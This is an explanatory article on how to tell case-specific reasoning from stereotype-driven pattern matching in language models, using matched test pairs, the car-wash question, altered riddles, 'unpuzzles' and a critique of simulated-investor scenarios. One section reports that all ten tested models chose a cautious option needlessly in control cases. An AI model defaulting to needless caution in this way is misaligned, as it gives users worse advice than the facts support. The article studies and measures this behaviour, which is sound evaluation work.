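# Telling reasoning from pattern matching in language models

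## What is the difference between reasoning about a case and recognising its type?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and answers questions in ordinary language. People increasingly ask it questions that call for a decision, such as how to read a puzzle, whether an act was wrong, or which of two shares to sell. A model may reach the right decision by working through the facts in the question, or because the question resembles many earlier ones that had the same answer. Both methods can produce the same words, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used.

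A well-known riddle shows the difference. A cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The explanation is that his horse is named Friday. If the cowboy leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. A solver who still brings up the horse has answered the familiar riddle instead of the question asked. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) assembled this pair and 29 others in *The Riddle Riddle* to separate what a problem looks like from what it requires.

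The two versions form a matched pair, which is two test cases that differ in only one fact. The tester picks a fact that should change the answer, or one that should not. The horse's name is the stereotype here. A stereotype is the answer or the features that usually go with a kind of case, and social stereotypes, which are about kinds of people, are one example. Pattern matching is deciding by how much a case resembles a familiar kind, whatever its particular facts imply. Case-specific reasoning is deciding in a way that changes when relevant facts change and stays the same when irrelevant ones do.

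That last definition can be put to work on the riddle directly.

| Change to the original riddle | Should the answer move? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cowboy leaves on Monday | Yes | Monday is three days after Friday, so there is no trick |
| The cowboy stays for seven days | Yes | A week after one Friday comes the next |
| The rider is a sheriff | No | The rider's job has no bearing on the calendar |
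| The town is in Texas | No | Neither has the place |

A fair test needs both relevant and irrelevant changes to the case. If the tester made only relevant changes, a model that gave a new answer after every edit would look sensitive to the facts. A model that never changed its answer would likewise look steady if the tester made only irrelevant changes.

The definition doesn't require a correct answer. Someone who counts three days from Friday and lands on Tuesday has reasoned about the case and made a mistake. The tester must also know in advance which facts matter, which is easy with a calendar and much harder with a moral dilemma. The definition concerns only outward behaviour, whereas Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define reasoning as the process of drawing conclusions from available information and emphasise the process over the conclusion. A behavioural test can't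 show that process directly, so the tester has to infer it from how answers depend on the facts, over enough cases to rule out luck.

### Recall, recognition and working from the facts

Pattern matching is easy to confuse with memorisation, and the difference matters for test design. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as the ability to reproduce or retrieve previously seen text almost word for word, which typically survives only small changes in wording. It depends on contamination, which means that a test item or its answer was in the model's training data. One way to look for it is to give a model the opening of an item and see whether it continues the text verbatim.

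A model can give a memorised answer even after working out the correct one. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses existing mathematics problems so that they ask for a different quantity. In one example, the answer to the original problem was 20 and the answer to the reversed version was −1. A model correctly computed 100 − 101 = −1, but then wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative and reached 20 through an incorrect subtraction. The paper calls this answer anchoring. It was more common with older collections of problems than with recent ones, which is consistent with the suspicion of contamination, since older problems have had more time to enter training data.

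Recognising a familiar structure is different from retrieving a stored copy. Suppose a doctor rides into a village on Tuesday, stays for two days and rides out on Tuesday. Quite possibly nobody has written that sentence before, but anyone who knows the cowboy riddle will answer at once, and correctly, that the horse is called Tuesday. If the doctor leaves on Thursday instead, the same habit gives the wrong answer, again on an item that no training text contains.

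This is why newly invented scenarios solve only part of the problem. They prevent a model from recalling a particular case, but not from recognising its type. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) invented the assets, prices and company stories in their financial scenarios and gave the assets names such as X427, which they checked against web searches. A model cannot recall what happened to Asset X427. But a question in which one holding has risen, another has fallen and the investor must sell one of them still resembles a textbook exercise, whatever the holdings are called. Yee and Koh acknowledge that scenarios that cannot exist in the training data may still have a structure that a model recognises.

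Reasoning about a case means working out the answer from its particular facts. Recognising the type of problem can be part of this, as long as recognition supplies only the method and not the answer. For example, an accountant who sees at a glance that a problem is about depreciation, and then calculates the answer from the figures given, has both recognised a type and reasoned about a case.

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) takes a middle position in the dispute over where language models sit between recall and reasoning. Its example is a prompt that reads "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", to which a model replies 12. The usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, so the model has picked up from the two examples that it should add one more, rather than just producing the most likely next text. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues call this context-directed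 extrapolation, in which the model uses the prompt to select what is relevant from its training data and extends it to the new item. They regard this as well short of advanced reasoning. Under the definition used here, that label matters less than whether the answer depends on the examples in the prompt. If the examples had added two instead of one, the answer should become 13, and a model that made such changes reliably, across many rules, would be following the facts in the prompt.

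### Performance, competence and a horse

Psychologists and linguists already had terms for the difference between giving a right answer and having the ability it seems to show. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965, and Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define both terms without referring to what a machine knows. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who freezes in the exam performs badly despite having it. A program that stored sums in an enormous table would answer correctly until it met a sum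 outside the table. One that had learned a general method of addition would still answer correctly, and Millière and Rathkopf would call it competent even if its method looked nothing like a human's.

The best-known case of performance without competence is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that in the early 1900s appeared to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Its owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, believed in its abilities, and a commission that examined the horse in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained the performance in *Clever Hans* (1907), using a method close to the matched pair. He gave the horse the same sorts of problem when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did.

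When Hans was shown numerals on cards, he tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials if the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum, and Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men knew the sum, he got 29 of 31. In tests with large blinders, 89% of answers were right when the horse could see the questioner and 6% when it certainly could not. As the taps reached the expected number, questioners jerked their heads slightly upward, usually without being aware of it, and the horse took this as its cue to stop.

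The horse's answers depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, which is irrelevant to arithmetic, and hardly at all on the facts that are relevant. Nobody had cheated. Hans was skilled at reading people, and this happened to give the right answer whenever someone he could see already knew it.

Several writers on AI have taken the horse as a warning. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) points to image-recognition systems that named everyday objects very accurately, but whose accuracy collapsed when researchers altered the pictures in ways no human could see. The systems had relied mostly on textures and other superficial features. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) suggests that for language models, the counterpart of the head movement may be a regularity in the text or the retrieval of similar training examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der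 Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same ambiguity with a classic test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs. Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, someone moves it to a green one while he is out, and the model has to predict where he will look. The model may answer "the blue one" because it keeps track of what Maxi believes, because the test and its answer were in its training data, or because of some surface cue in the story. Making the cupboard doors transparent changes the right answer, so testing the model on that version narrows the possible explanations.

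Testing a language model is harder than testing Hans. The horse's cue came from outside the problem, and blinders removed it. A language model's cue is often the wording of the problem itself, which the tester cannot remove without removing the problem. The tester can instead leave the cue in place and change the facts of the problem, as the Monday version of the riddle does.

Wrong answers need to be interpreted as carefully as right ones. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that had already learned a general method for a kind of addition but still gave wrong answers, because memorised answers interfered with it. The model that computed −1 and then wrote 20 looks like a similar case. Limits on computation can also hide an ability, much as a student may fail to do a sum in their head but solve it on paper. Many models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps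 before answering, and the same model may fail without it and succeed with it. So a wrong answer to the Monday version is good evidence that the model followed the stereotype on that occasion, but weak evidence that it cannot count days.

Mondorf and Plank concluded in 2024 that language models tended to rely on surface patterns rather than sophisticated reasoning, and Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argued in 2025 that models could not apply what they had learned to truly new problems. As of late 2026, models have proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades, and so had no published proof to recall. It is therefore no longer useful to ask whether models can reason at all. But a model that can produce a difficult proof can still answer a question by recognising its type, as when it tells someone that the horse's name is Friday, so it remains an open question each time whether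 a given decision rested on the facts of the case.

### Profiles and behavioural parameters

Unlike riddles, many tasks given to language models have no answer that everyone can check. In some of these tasks, the model has to decide as somebody else would. Economists, for instance, use models as stand-ins for investors by including a profile in the prompt that describes the person the model should act as. One of Yee and Koh's profiles describes an investor who concentrates on protecting capital and finds losses particularly painful, but it doesn't specify the investor's individual choices.

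From the choices that follow, a researcher can infer a behavioural parameter, a number that summarises a tendency. The one that matters most here is loss aversion, written λ (the Greek letter lambda): how many times more a loss weighs in a choice than an equal gain. Yee and Koh measure it with gambles that offer an even chance of winning some amount X or losing $100. In the simplest version of the calculation, a person is indifferent between taking the gamble and leaving it when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

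½ × X = ½ × λ × 100, and therefore λ = X / 100.

Someone who is indifferent when X is $225 has λ = 2.25, because each side of the equation then comes to 112.5. That person turns down a chance to win $150, even though the gamble pays $25 on average. Someone with λ = 1 would accept anything above $100. In practice, the researcher looks for the amount at which a person stops refusing and starts accepting. If someone refuses at $220 and accepts at $230, λ lies between 2.2 and 2.3. Yee and Koh use 2.25 as their human benchmark and cite estimates from 1.8 to 2.7.

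The estimate of λ depends on an assumption about how value grows with money. Prospect theory, the account of risky choice that λ comes from, raises amounts to a power so that each additional dollar counts for a little less. With a power of 0.88 for both gains and losses, indifference at $225 implies a λ of about 2.04. Two values of λ are comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

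Profiles give models a new way to pattern match, because a model can respond to the type of person described and ignore the amounts at stake. Suppose the loss-averse investor is offered an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $100. With λ = 2.25, the investor should accept, since any win above $225 is enough. A model that follows the stereotype of a person who hates losses would refuse. If it refuses every gamble under this profile, it will seem very loss-averse, but its choices will have no point where it switches from refusing to accepting, and so no definite λ.

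### Three tests and a standard

In February 2026, Yee and Koh proposed three ways to tell such a model from one that attends to the particulars. The first uses adversarial scenarios, test cases in which the stereotype gives one answer and the stated facts require another, like the $1,000 gamble. The second is cross-task consistency, or agreement between values of one trait recovered from different tasks. The λ found with gambles should therefore go with a stronger disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell assets that have gained and keep those that have lost. The third is cross-parameter structure, the pattern of positive, negative and absent correlations among different traits. Overconfident investors, for example, should follow the crowd less because they trust their own information, whereas a blanket stereotype of the irrational investor would raise both tendencies together.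 Yee and Koh judge the results by functional validity, which is whether a model's behaviour is fit for a stated use, in their case economic research. This standard does not require settling what process produces the behaviour.

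## How is a scenario built so that the stereotype gives the wrong answer?

An adversarial scenario needs a stereotype strong enough to mislead and a fact that overrules it. A question that spread on social media in February 2026 has both. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. People usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a later test of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

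A tester can build scenarios of this kind in five steps:

1. Name the stereotype and the answer it gives. In the example, people walk to places that are close.
2. Write facts that make a different answer right. The errand is to wash the car, so the car has to come along.
3. Decide which answers will count as a pass before any model sees the scenario.
4. Write a control, which is a matched version in which the stereotype's answer is right. The person goes to the car wash to buy a gift card, and can walk.
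5. Repeat both versions with different wording and with the options in a different order.

### Facts that reverse the answer

A scenario may not evoke the stereotype it is meant to test. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), an audit of the advice that language models give to autistic users, checks for this. The researchers put a sentence such as "I have poor social skills" before a scenario in some runs and "I have good social skills" in others, with five phrasings for each trait, and counted how often a model recommended each option. If the recommendations hardly differ, the scenario has little to do with the stereotype, and a model can pass without having to resist it.

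The facts must also leave only one defensible answer. Li and colleagues started with 141 candidate scenarios and had five people judge each version. They kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact differed between versions. This left 100 scenarios. One rejected scenario relied on the assumption that a jewellery shop cannot replace a watch battery, though many do. Another relied on the assumption that household bleach cannot be used to chlorinate a pool, though it can. A model could have failed either one by using accurate information that the scenario's author had missed.

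The edit should be small. In an earlier collection by the same group, the two versions differed in length by ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 pairs met the standard that the group later adopted. With that many differences, an answer may change for reasons unrelated to the fact under test. In the later set, the lengths differ by two words at most, and one pair just replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) has even shorter items. In one, a glass on a table breaks if Ali bumps it but not if Ali bumps the lamp. Replacing the glass with a vase or a cup gives the tester a new wording with the same answer.

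A scenario should also offer no easy way to reach the right answer without reasoning. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether programs could tell if one sentence follows from another. They suspected that programs relied on shared words, and so would wrongly infer "the actor paid the judge" from "the actor was paid by the judge". They left out pairs like "the student read the book" and "the book read the student", because a program could reject the second sentence as absurd without noticing the order of the words.

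### Why the control is needed

McCoy and colleagues examined three such shortcuts. For each, they wrote five sentence templates in which the shortcut gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from every template. They tested four programs, including a leading language model of the time. The programs were nearly perfect when the shortcut gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it gave the wrong one, where guessing would have given 50%. Anyone who had tested them only on the first kind of example would have concluded that they understood grammar.

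Using only the unfavourable half leads to the opposite mistake. A program that always answered "it does not follow" would score 100% on it without understanding anything. The car-wash question has the same weakness. A model might answer "drive" because it has noticed where the car must be, or because it treats driving as the safe choice in any question about walking or driving. The gift-card version separates these two models, because the cautious one still answers "drive".

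Li and colleagues turn this into a score. Let p_A be the share of adversarial versions in which a model picks the option that the hidden requirement calls for, such as driving, and p_R the share of controls in which it picks that same option. Their measure, selectivity, is

S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always drives has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so S = 0. A model that always walks also has S = 0. Only a model that drives to wash the car and walks to buy the gift card reaches S = 1.

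They applied the measure to the July 2026 versions of ten models. All ten chose the cautious option needlessly more often than they missed a real requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly every adversarial version right and ranked first by the usual count, but it also chose the cautious option in 18% of the controls and ranked fourth on selectivity. GPT-5.4 got 92% of the adversarial versions right and chose the cautious option in 31% of the controls, for an S of 0.61. The human raters' figures were about 96% and 10%, but the comparison somewhat favors them because their ratings were also used to choose which scenarios to keep.

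Without a control, failures are easier to interpret than passes. *BrainBench* (2026) is a set of brainteasers in which the answer that suits most similar-sounding questions is wrong. Models averaged 40% on its car-wash type of question, and the paper attributes the errors to surface heuristics. That explanation is plausible even though the set has no matched controls. When Li and colleagues tested ten models on 100 pairs, they found only one case in which a model usually chose wrongly in both versions. A model that recommends walking to get the car washed will therefore almost certainly also recommend walking to buy the gift card. The 40% of answers that were right could still come from either noticing the requirement or habitual caution.

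Controls also expose false improvements. In one prompt, Li and colleagues told a model to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 did as well as before on the adversarial versions, but its rate of needless caution on the controls rose by 31 percentage points, a harm that a test without controls would have missed.

When a fact comes in degrees, a tester can vary it along a scale. In a separate experiment on seven models with published weights, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the probabilities that each model gave to "walk" and "drive". They tested the car wash, where distance should make no difference, and a coffee shop, where it should. In every model, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both errands, and washing the car only shifted the whole curve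 towards driving. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that favoured driving to the car wash at 100 metres, but it barely preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough to produce the right answer. Its answer for the car wash was right at every distance, but distance still affected how strongly it preferred driving.

Anchoring, the pull of a number someone has just seen on their own estimate, needs a different control, because a number may or may not deserve attention. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes one. The researchers show a model a high or a low number, and attribute it either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable source. They then calculate

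anchoring index = ln(estimate after high number ÷ estimate after low number) ÷ ln(high number ÷ low number).

Suppose the true figure is 150 and the two numbers are 225 and 100. If the model's estimates are 180 and 120, they differ by a factor of 1.5 while the numbers differ by a factor of 2.25, and the index is 0.5. An index of 0 means the number had no effect. The index should be 0 for the random number but may be higher for the reliable one. Subtracting one index from the other gives a counterpart of S. A small difference is not always a failure, because a model that can produce the true figure unaided may reasonably be unaffected by either source.

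### Scoring, wording and order

Fixing the pass criterion in advance stops a tester from adjusting it to fit the results. Li and colleagues registered their analysis beforehand and froze each batch of scenarios before any model answered it. They relaxed one rule, lowering the minimum score for how natural a scenario sounds from 4 to 3 out of 5, because the original limit would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria. They based this change on the human ratings alone and recorded it, so readers can judge whether it matters.

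The grading criterion also has to suit each version. When the same researchers used GPT-5.4 as a grader and gave it the requirement behind each adversarial version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the controls as wrong because it applied the requirement to controls that didn't have it. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 answers in the sample correctly.

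Wording and order matter because a model may favour option A or be affected by the length of a question. Li and colleagues put the option that the requirement calls for in position A in 43 scenarios and in position B in 57, and asked each question seven times. They also tested questions that state the requirement outright, for example by mentioning that the couch is far too heavy to carry. For comparison, they added an equally long clause about the couch's light grey cover. This irrelevant clause had almost no effect on any model, so they could attribute the improvements from the relevant clause to its content.

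### Yee and Koh's investment scenarios

*Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (Yee and Sharma, 2026) is the current version of Yee and Koh's study of simulated investors. It covers four models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Six profiles describe an investor who is rational, loss-averse, overconfident, prone to follow the crowd, drawn to companies that resemble past successes, or convinced that trends persist. The main experiments had 100 simulated investors for each combination of the six profiles, eight biases and four models, or 19,200 in all.

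For the adversarial test, Yee and Sharma wrote ten scenarios for each of eight biases and set a pass mark of 70%. The table gives the lowest and highest share of scenarios that any of the four models passed.

| Bias | What an investor with this bias does | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | Follows the crowd against better information of their own | 85–95% |
| Loss aversion | Gives a loss more weight than an equal gain | 79–88% |
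| Extrapolation | Expects recent returns to continue | 72–81% |
| Disposition effect | Sells assets that have gained and keeps those that have lost | 65–88% |
| Overconfidence | Gives forecast ranges that are too narrow | 58–71% |
| Probability weighting | Gives too much weight to small chances of large prizes | 51–65% |
| Anchoring | Lets an irrelevant number pull a valuation towards it | 8–18% |
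| Representativeness | Judges a company by its story instead of its accounts | 5–15% |

One of the disposition scenarios shows how the test should work. An investor bought two assets at $100 each. One now stands at $85 and the other at $115, both have the same expected return from here on, and the investor must sell one today. The tax rules allow the investor to deduct 10% of a loss at a tax rate of 30%. Selling the loser therefore saves

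$15 × 10% × 30% = $0.45 per share,

and selling the winner saves nothing. The disposition effect favours selling the winner, so the bias and the stated facts give opposite answers. To pass, a model has to sell the loser and mention the tax.

One herding scenario can be solved without arithmetic. An investor has a signal that is always accurate and points to option A, while 15 of 16 earlier participants chose B. The signal could not have pointed to A if B were correct, so the investor should choose A however strong the crowd's evidence for B may be.

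In the other herding scenario in the paper's appendix, an expert on medical devices judges a device safe and should again trust her own judgment over a crowd, this time of restaurant managers. A model that never followed a crowd would pass both scenarios, and Yee and Sharma describe no control in which the crowd is right. An easy way to write one would be to make A and B equally likely at the start, make the investor's signal right only 60% of the time, and have each of the other 16 act independently on a signal of the same quality. Every signal for B then multiplies the odds on B by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and every signal for A divides them by 1.5. With 15 signals for B and two for A, counting the investor's own, the odds on B are 1.5¹³, or about 195 to 1. A model that reasons about the case should join the crowd. Until someone runs such a version, the 85–95% for herding could reflect a general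 preference for trusting oneself.

The pass mark is also less demanding than it looks, because random guessing on ten two-option questions would get seven or more right about 17% of the time. Asking the same ten questions repeatedly makes a model's score on them more precise, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other questions. Yee and Sharma also applied the mark inconsistently. They present a 70% pass rate as a requirement for moderate validation, but they rate their calibration of anchoring as strong and their calibration of probability weighting as moderate based on how close the models came to human values.

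### Flaws in the printed scenarios

The appendix prints 12 of the 80 scenarios. In four of those 12, a model that simply followed the bias would pass.

Two of these scenarios are about the disposition effect. In the rebalancing scenario, an investor wants 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, and must restore that split after stocks have risen by 30% and bonds have stayed flat. The right move is to sell stocks, which are the winners, and the disposition effect also predicts selling winners. Yee and Sharma list the stereotypical error as a reluctance to sell winners, which is the opposite of the bias. The scenario's figures are also wrong. After a 30% rise, stocks that were worth 60 out of 100 are worth 78 out of 118, or 66% of the portfolio, not the 72% given in the scenario. Stocks would have to rise by about 71% to reach that share.

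The other scenario compares an asset that has gained 20% but has just lost a major contract with an asset that is down 10% and performing as expected. The passing answer is again to sell the winner. The model must also cite the company's poor results to pass, so only its stated reason can distinguish reasoning from habit. But a model that sells winners by habit can still mention the lost contract, because it is in the question.

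The probability-weighting scenario offers three assets:

| Asset | Chance of a payoff | Payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| B | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| C | 10% | $40,000 | $4,000 |

Asset C has the same small chance of paying out as B but a smaller prize, and a model passes if it avoids C and explains why. Someone who prefers long shots would also avoid C, because B is the better long shot. The scenario therefore tests whether a model can spot an inferior option, not whether it has the bias. Removing B would fix this. A model told to maximise its average payoff would then have to choose A over C, and one that preferred long shots would fail.

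In the loss-aversion scenario, Yee and Sharma describe a gamble in two ways that they treat as equivalent, and a model passes if it chooses consistently. In the first description, an investor has an even chance of gaining $150 or losing $100, which is worth $25 on average. In the second, the investor can accept a certain $100 or "risk for $150". If that risk is also an even chance, it is worth only $75 on average, so an investor who goes by averages should take the first gamble and refuse the second. A model that made these correct choices would fail for inconsistency, while a loss-averse model that refused both gambles would pass.

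In an equivalent pair, the investor would start with $100 and choose between keeping it and taking an even chance of ending with $250 or nothing. Every outcome would be $100 higher than in the original gamble, and taking the risk would still be worth $25 more on average than declining it.

Two other scenarios conflict, because noticing that a series alternates can make a model fail one and pass the other. To test overconfidence, Yee and Sharma list a company's quarterly earnings in millions of dollars as 2.1, 5.7, 1.3, 8.2, 2.8, 6.1, 3.4 and 7.5, and ask for a range that has an 80% chance of containing the next figure. A model passes if its range is at least $5 million wide. But the series alternates between low and high quarters, and the next should be low, so a careful reader might answer $1 million to $4 million and fail. To test extrapolation, they list monthly returns that alternate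 between gains and losses. A model passes by noticing the alternation and predicting a loss.

These flaws make the pass rates for the disposition effect, probability weighting and loss aversion hard to interpret. The 68 scenarios outside the appendix may be better, but the ones in it are presumably a fair sample, since Yee and Sharma say the rest have the same structure.

### Which investor was answering?

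Yee and Sharma do not say which profile they gave the models for the adversarial scenarios or how many times the models answered each one. They must have repeated at least some scenarios, since ten scenarios answered once each can't produce a pass rate of 88%. The profile matters because it can change the right answer. An investor with a λ of 2.25 should refuse the gamble of $150 against $100, so refusing is correct under a loss-averse profile. It is wrong under the rational profile, which tells the model to go by expected values.

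The same doubt applies to the lowest pass rates in the study. In the representativeness scenario, a healthcare company has a "revolutionary" story, $2 million in revenue, $15 million in expenses and $50 million in debt. To pass, a model must rate the company's quality at 4 out of 10 or lower and cite its financial distress. Yee and Sharma take pass rates of 5–15% as evidence of pattern matching. But one of their profiles describes an investor who evaluates companies by how well they fit the pattern of successful businesses. A model given that profile may have rated the company highly because it was following instructions, whereas a high rating under the rational profile would be a serious failure. The published rates do not distinguish these cases, but reporting results separately for each profile would.

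The low pass rate on anchoring, under one in five, is just as puzzling. In the printed scenario, an asset priced at $200 has just gone bankrupt with a liquidation value of $5, and any valuation up to $10 passes, so models could copy the answer from the question. Either the other nine scenarios are much harder, or something in the set-up pushed valuations up.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found separate evidence of anchoring in newer models. When they bargained over a price, the final price stayed close to the initial anchor. This need not be a mistake, since an opening offer can indicate what the other side will accept. Sellers also tended to open with common, salient amounts whatever the item was worth to them. This is more telling, because an answer that stays the same when a relevant fact changes is what pattern matching would look like.

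The tax scenario is the soundest of the three on the disposition effect, but a model can still pass it through a different kind of pattern matching. Selling losers to save tax is standard advice known as tax-loss harvesting, which is also the title Yee and Sharma give the scenario. A model that associates a loss and a tax rule with "sell the loser" will pass without multiplying anything. Even when a scenario defeats the stereotype its author had in mind, a model may still pass by following another one.

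A matched pair can also counter this second stereotype. Suppose the broker charges a fee for selling the loser but not for selling the winner. If the fee is 20 cents a share, the investor still comes out 25 cents a share ahead by selling the loser. If the fee is $1 a share, selling the loser costs 55 cents a share more than it saves, so the investor should sell the winner. A model that changes its answer when the fee changes has done more than recognise tax-loss harvesting, but weighing a benefit against a fee is also a familiar type of exercise.

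## What do models do when a familiar puzzle is changed?

Puzzles avoid several problems of the investment scenarios. Most have an answer that anyone can check, no profile changes what counts as correct, and a famous puzzle has a strong stereotype. Early work of this kind used counterfactual tasks, which are ordinary tasks under unfamiliar conditions. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) reports that models such as GPT-4 added well in base ten but much worse in other number bases. When researchers slightly changed the starting positions of chess pieces, the models did no better than guessing at judging whether moves were legal.

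### The riddle experiment

Fascendini and colleagues gave nine models both riddles in each of their 30 pairs, ten times each, and collected 5,400 responses. They asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Another language model judged whether each answer was right and whether it relied on a trick, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 responses. For comparison, 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool each wrote answers to three real riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit.

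The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right compared with 50.5% of the real ones. The last column of the table shows how many of the 30 real riddles each model could complete almost word for word from the opening.

| Solver | Real riddles right | Altered riddles right | Real riddles recalled |
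|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Human participants | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

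Most of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles (90.8%) came from answering as if there were a trick when there wasn't one. People's errors were more mixed, with 57.6% of their mistakes on real riddles coming from taking the question literally.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the other eight models, which averaged about 46% on the altered riddles. It beat the human average on both real and altered riddles. People looked for a trick in 63% of real riddles and 12% of altered ones, which gives them a score of 52 percentage points on the car-wash study's selectivity measure. The nine models together scored 33 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 94, while Claude Opus 4.6, which looked for a trick in more than three quarters of the altered riddles, scored about 20.

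None of the 5,400 responses came from a model in reasoning mode. The researchers had to turn that mode off for Qwen3.5 because its long responses kept exceeding the time limit. The models had little room to work anything out in a definitive answer with one sentence of explanation, so the scores measure something close to a first reaction.

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but they found that some real riddles also have sensible literal answers and some altered ones allow a trick answer. The scores above are fairly generous because they count these alternatives as correct. In the study's version of the cowboy riddle, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, and a model could still pass by answering that the horse is called Sunday and the day was Monday. About one in twenty responses to altered riddles gave a trick answer that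 counted as correct. The original, stricter scoring produced the same pattern for both people and models, with people getting 36.7% of the real riddles and 77.4% of the altered ones right.

### Remembering the original

Many of the real riddles were probably in the models' training data. When Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each riddle's words, all nine models could complete the one that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears". There were other riddles that none of the models could complete.

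Better recall of a riddle was associated with higher accuracy on it but lower accuracy on its altered version. For each increase of one standard deviation in recall, the odds ratio was 1.43 for the original and 0.76 for the altered version. A standard deviation measures how far scores spread around their average, and odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. If a model starts at 50% accuracy on both versions, an increase of one standard deviation corresponds to about 59% accuracy on the original and 43% on the altered version.

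This is better evidence of pattern matching than the difference in average scores. Altered riddles might be harder for models for an unrelated reason, but that wouldn't explain why recalling the original makes them harder still. However, a model can recall the original and still answer the altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recalled 43% of the riddles, yet their scores on the altered versions were 51 points apart.

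The human comparison doesn't show whether people who already know the riddles would make the same mistake. The researchers excluded answers from participants who knew a riddle, which removed only eight answers, so nearly all the participants were new to the riddles. Someone who has told the cowboy joke for years might also mention the horse before noticing that the cowboy left on Monday. Testing people who know the riddles by heart would show how much of the difference between people and models comes from familiarity.

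### Puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made similar changes to 97 well-known puzzles, mostly about logic and mathematics. They edited each one just enough to make its answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles".

One original puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and the proof uses remainders. The numbers 13, 15 and 17 leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by 3. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two groups and adds two to the third. Subtracting one and adding two have the same effect on a remainder after division by 3, so the three remainders always stay different from each other. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two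 groups would be empty and would both have a remainder of 0.

The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, leaving all the chameleons maroon. Gemini 1.5 Pro worked through the remainders anyway and concluded that the chameleons could not all become the same color. OpenAI's o1 answered yes, but only because the remainders no longer ruled it out, and it never mentioned pairing the two equal groups. A grader who looked only at the final answer would have missed that o1 was still using the method for the old puzzle.

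All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%.

Malek and colleagues tested whether the models failed the unpuzzles because they couldn't handle even the simpler logic. They rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with the same logic in a new setting. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two clubs meet, both switch to the third. Nine models averaged 68% on the original versions of these 64 puzzles, 52% on the unpuzzles and 62% on the rewritten versions. Every model did better on the rewritten versions than on the unpuzzles, and on average the new setting recovered about two thirds of the loss.

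The way the researchers chose the items probably exaggerates that recovery. They told the people writing unpuzzles to try again if large models solved them, which favours difficult items. But they kept a rewritten version only if the model that produced it could also solve it, which favours easy ones.

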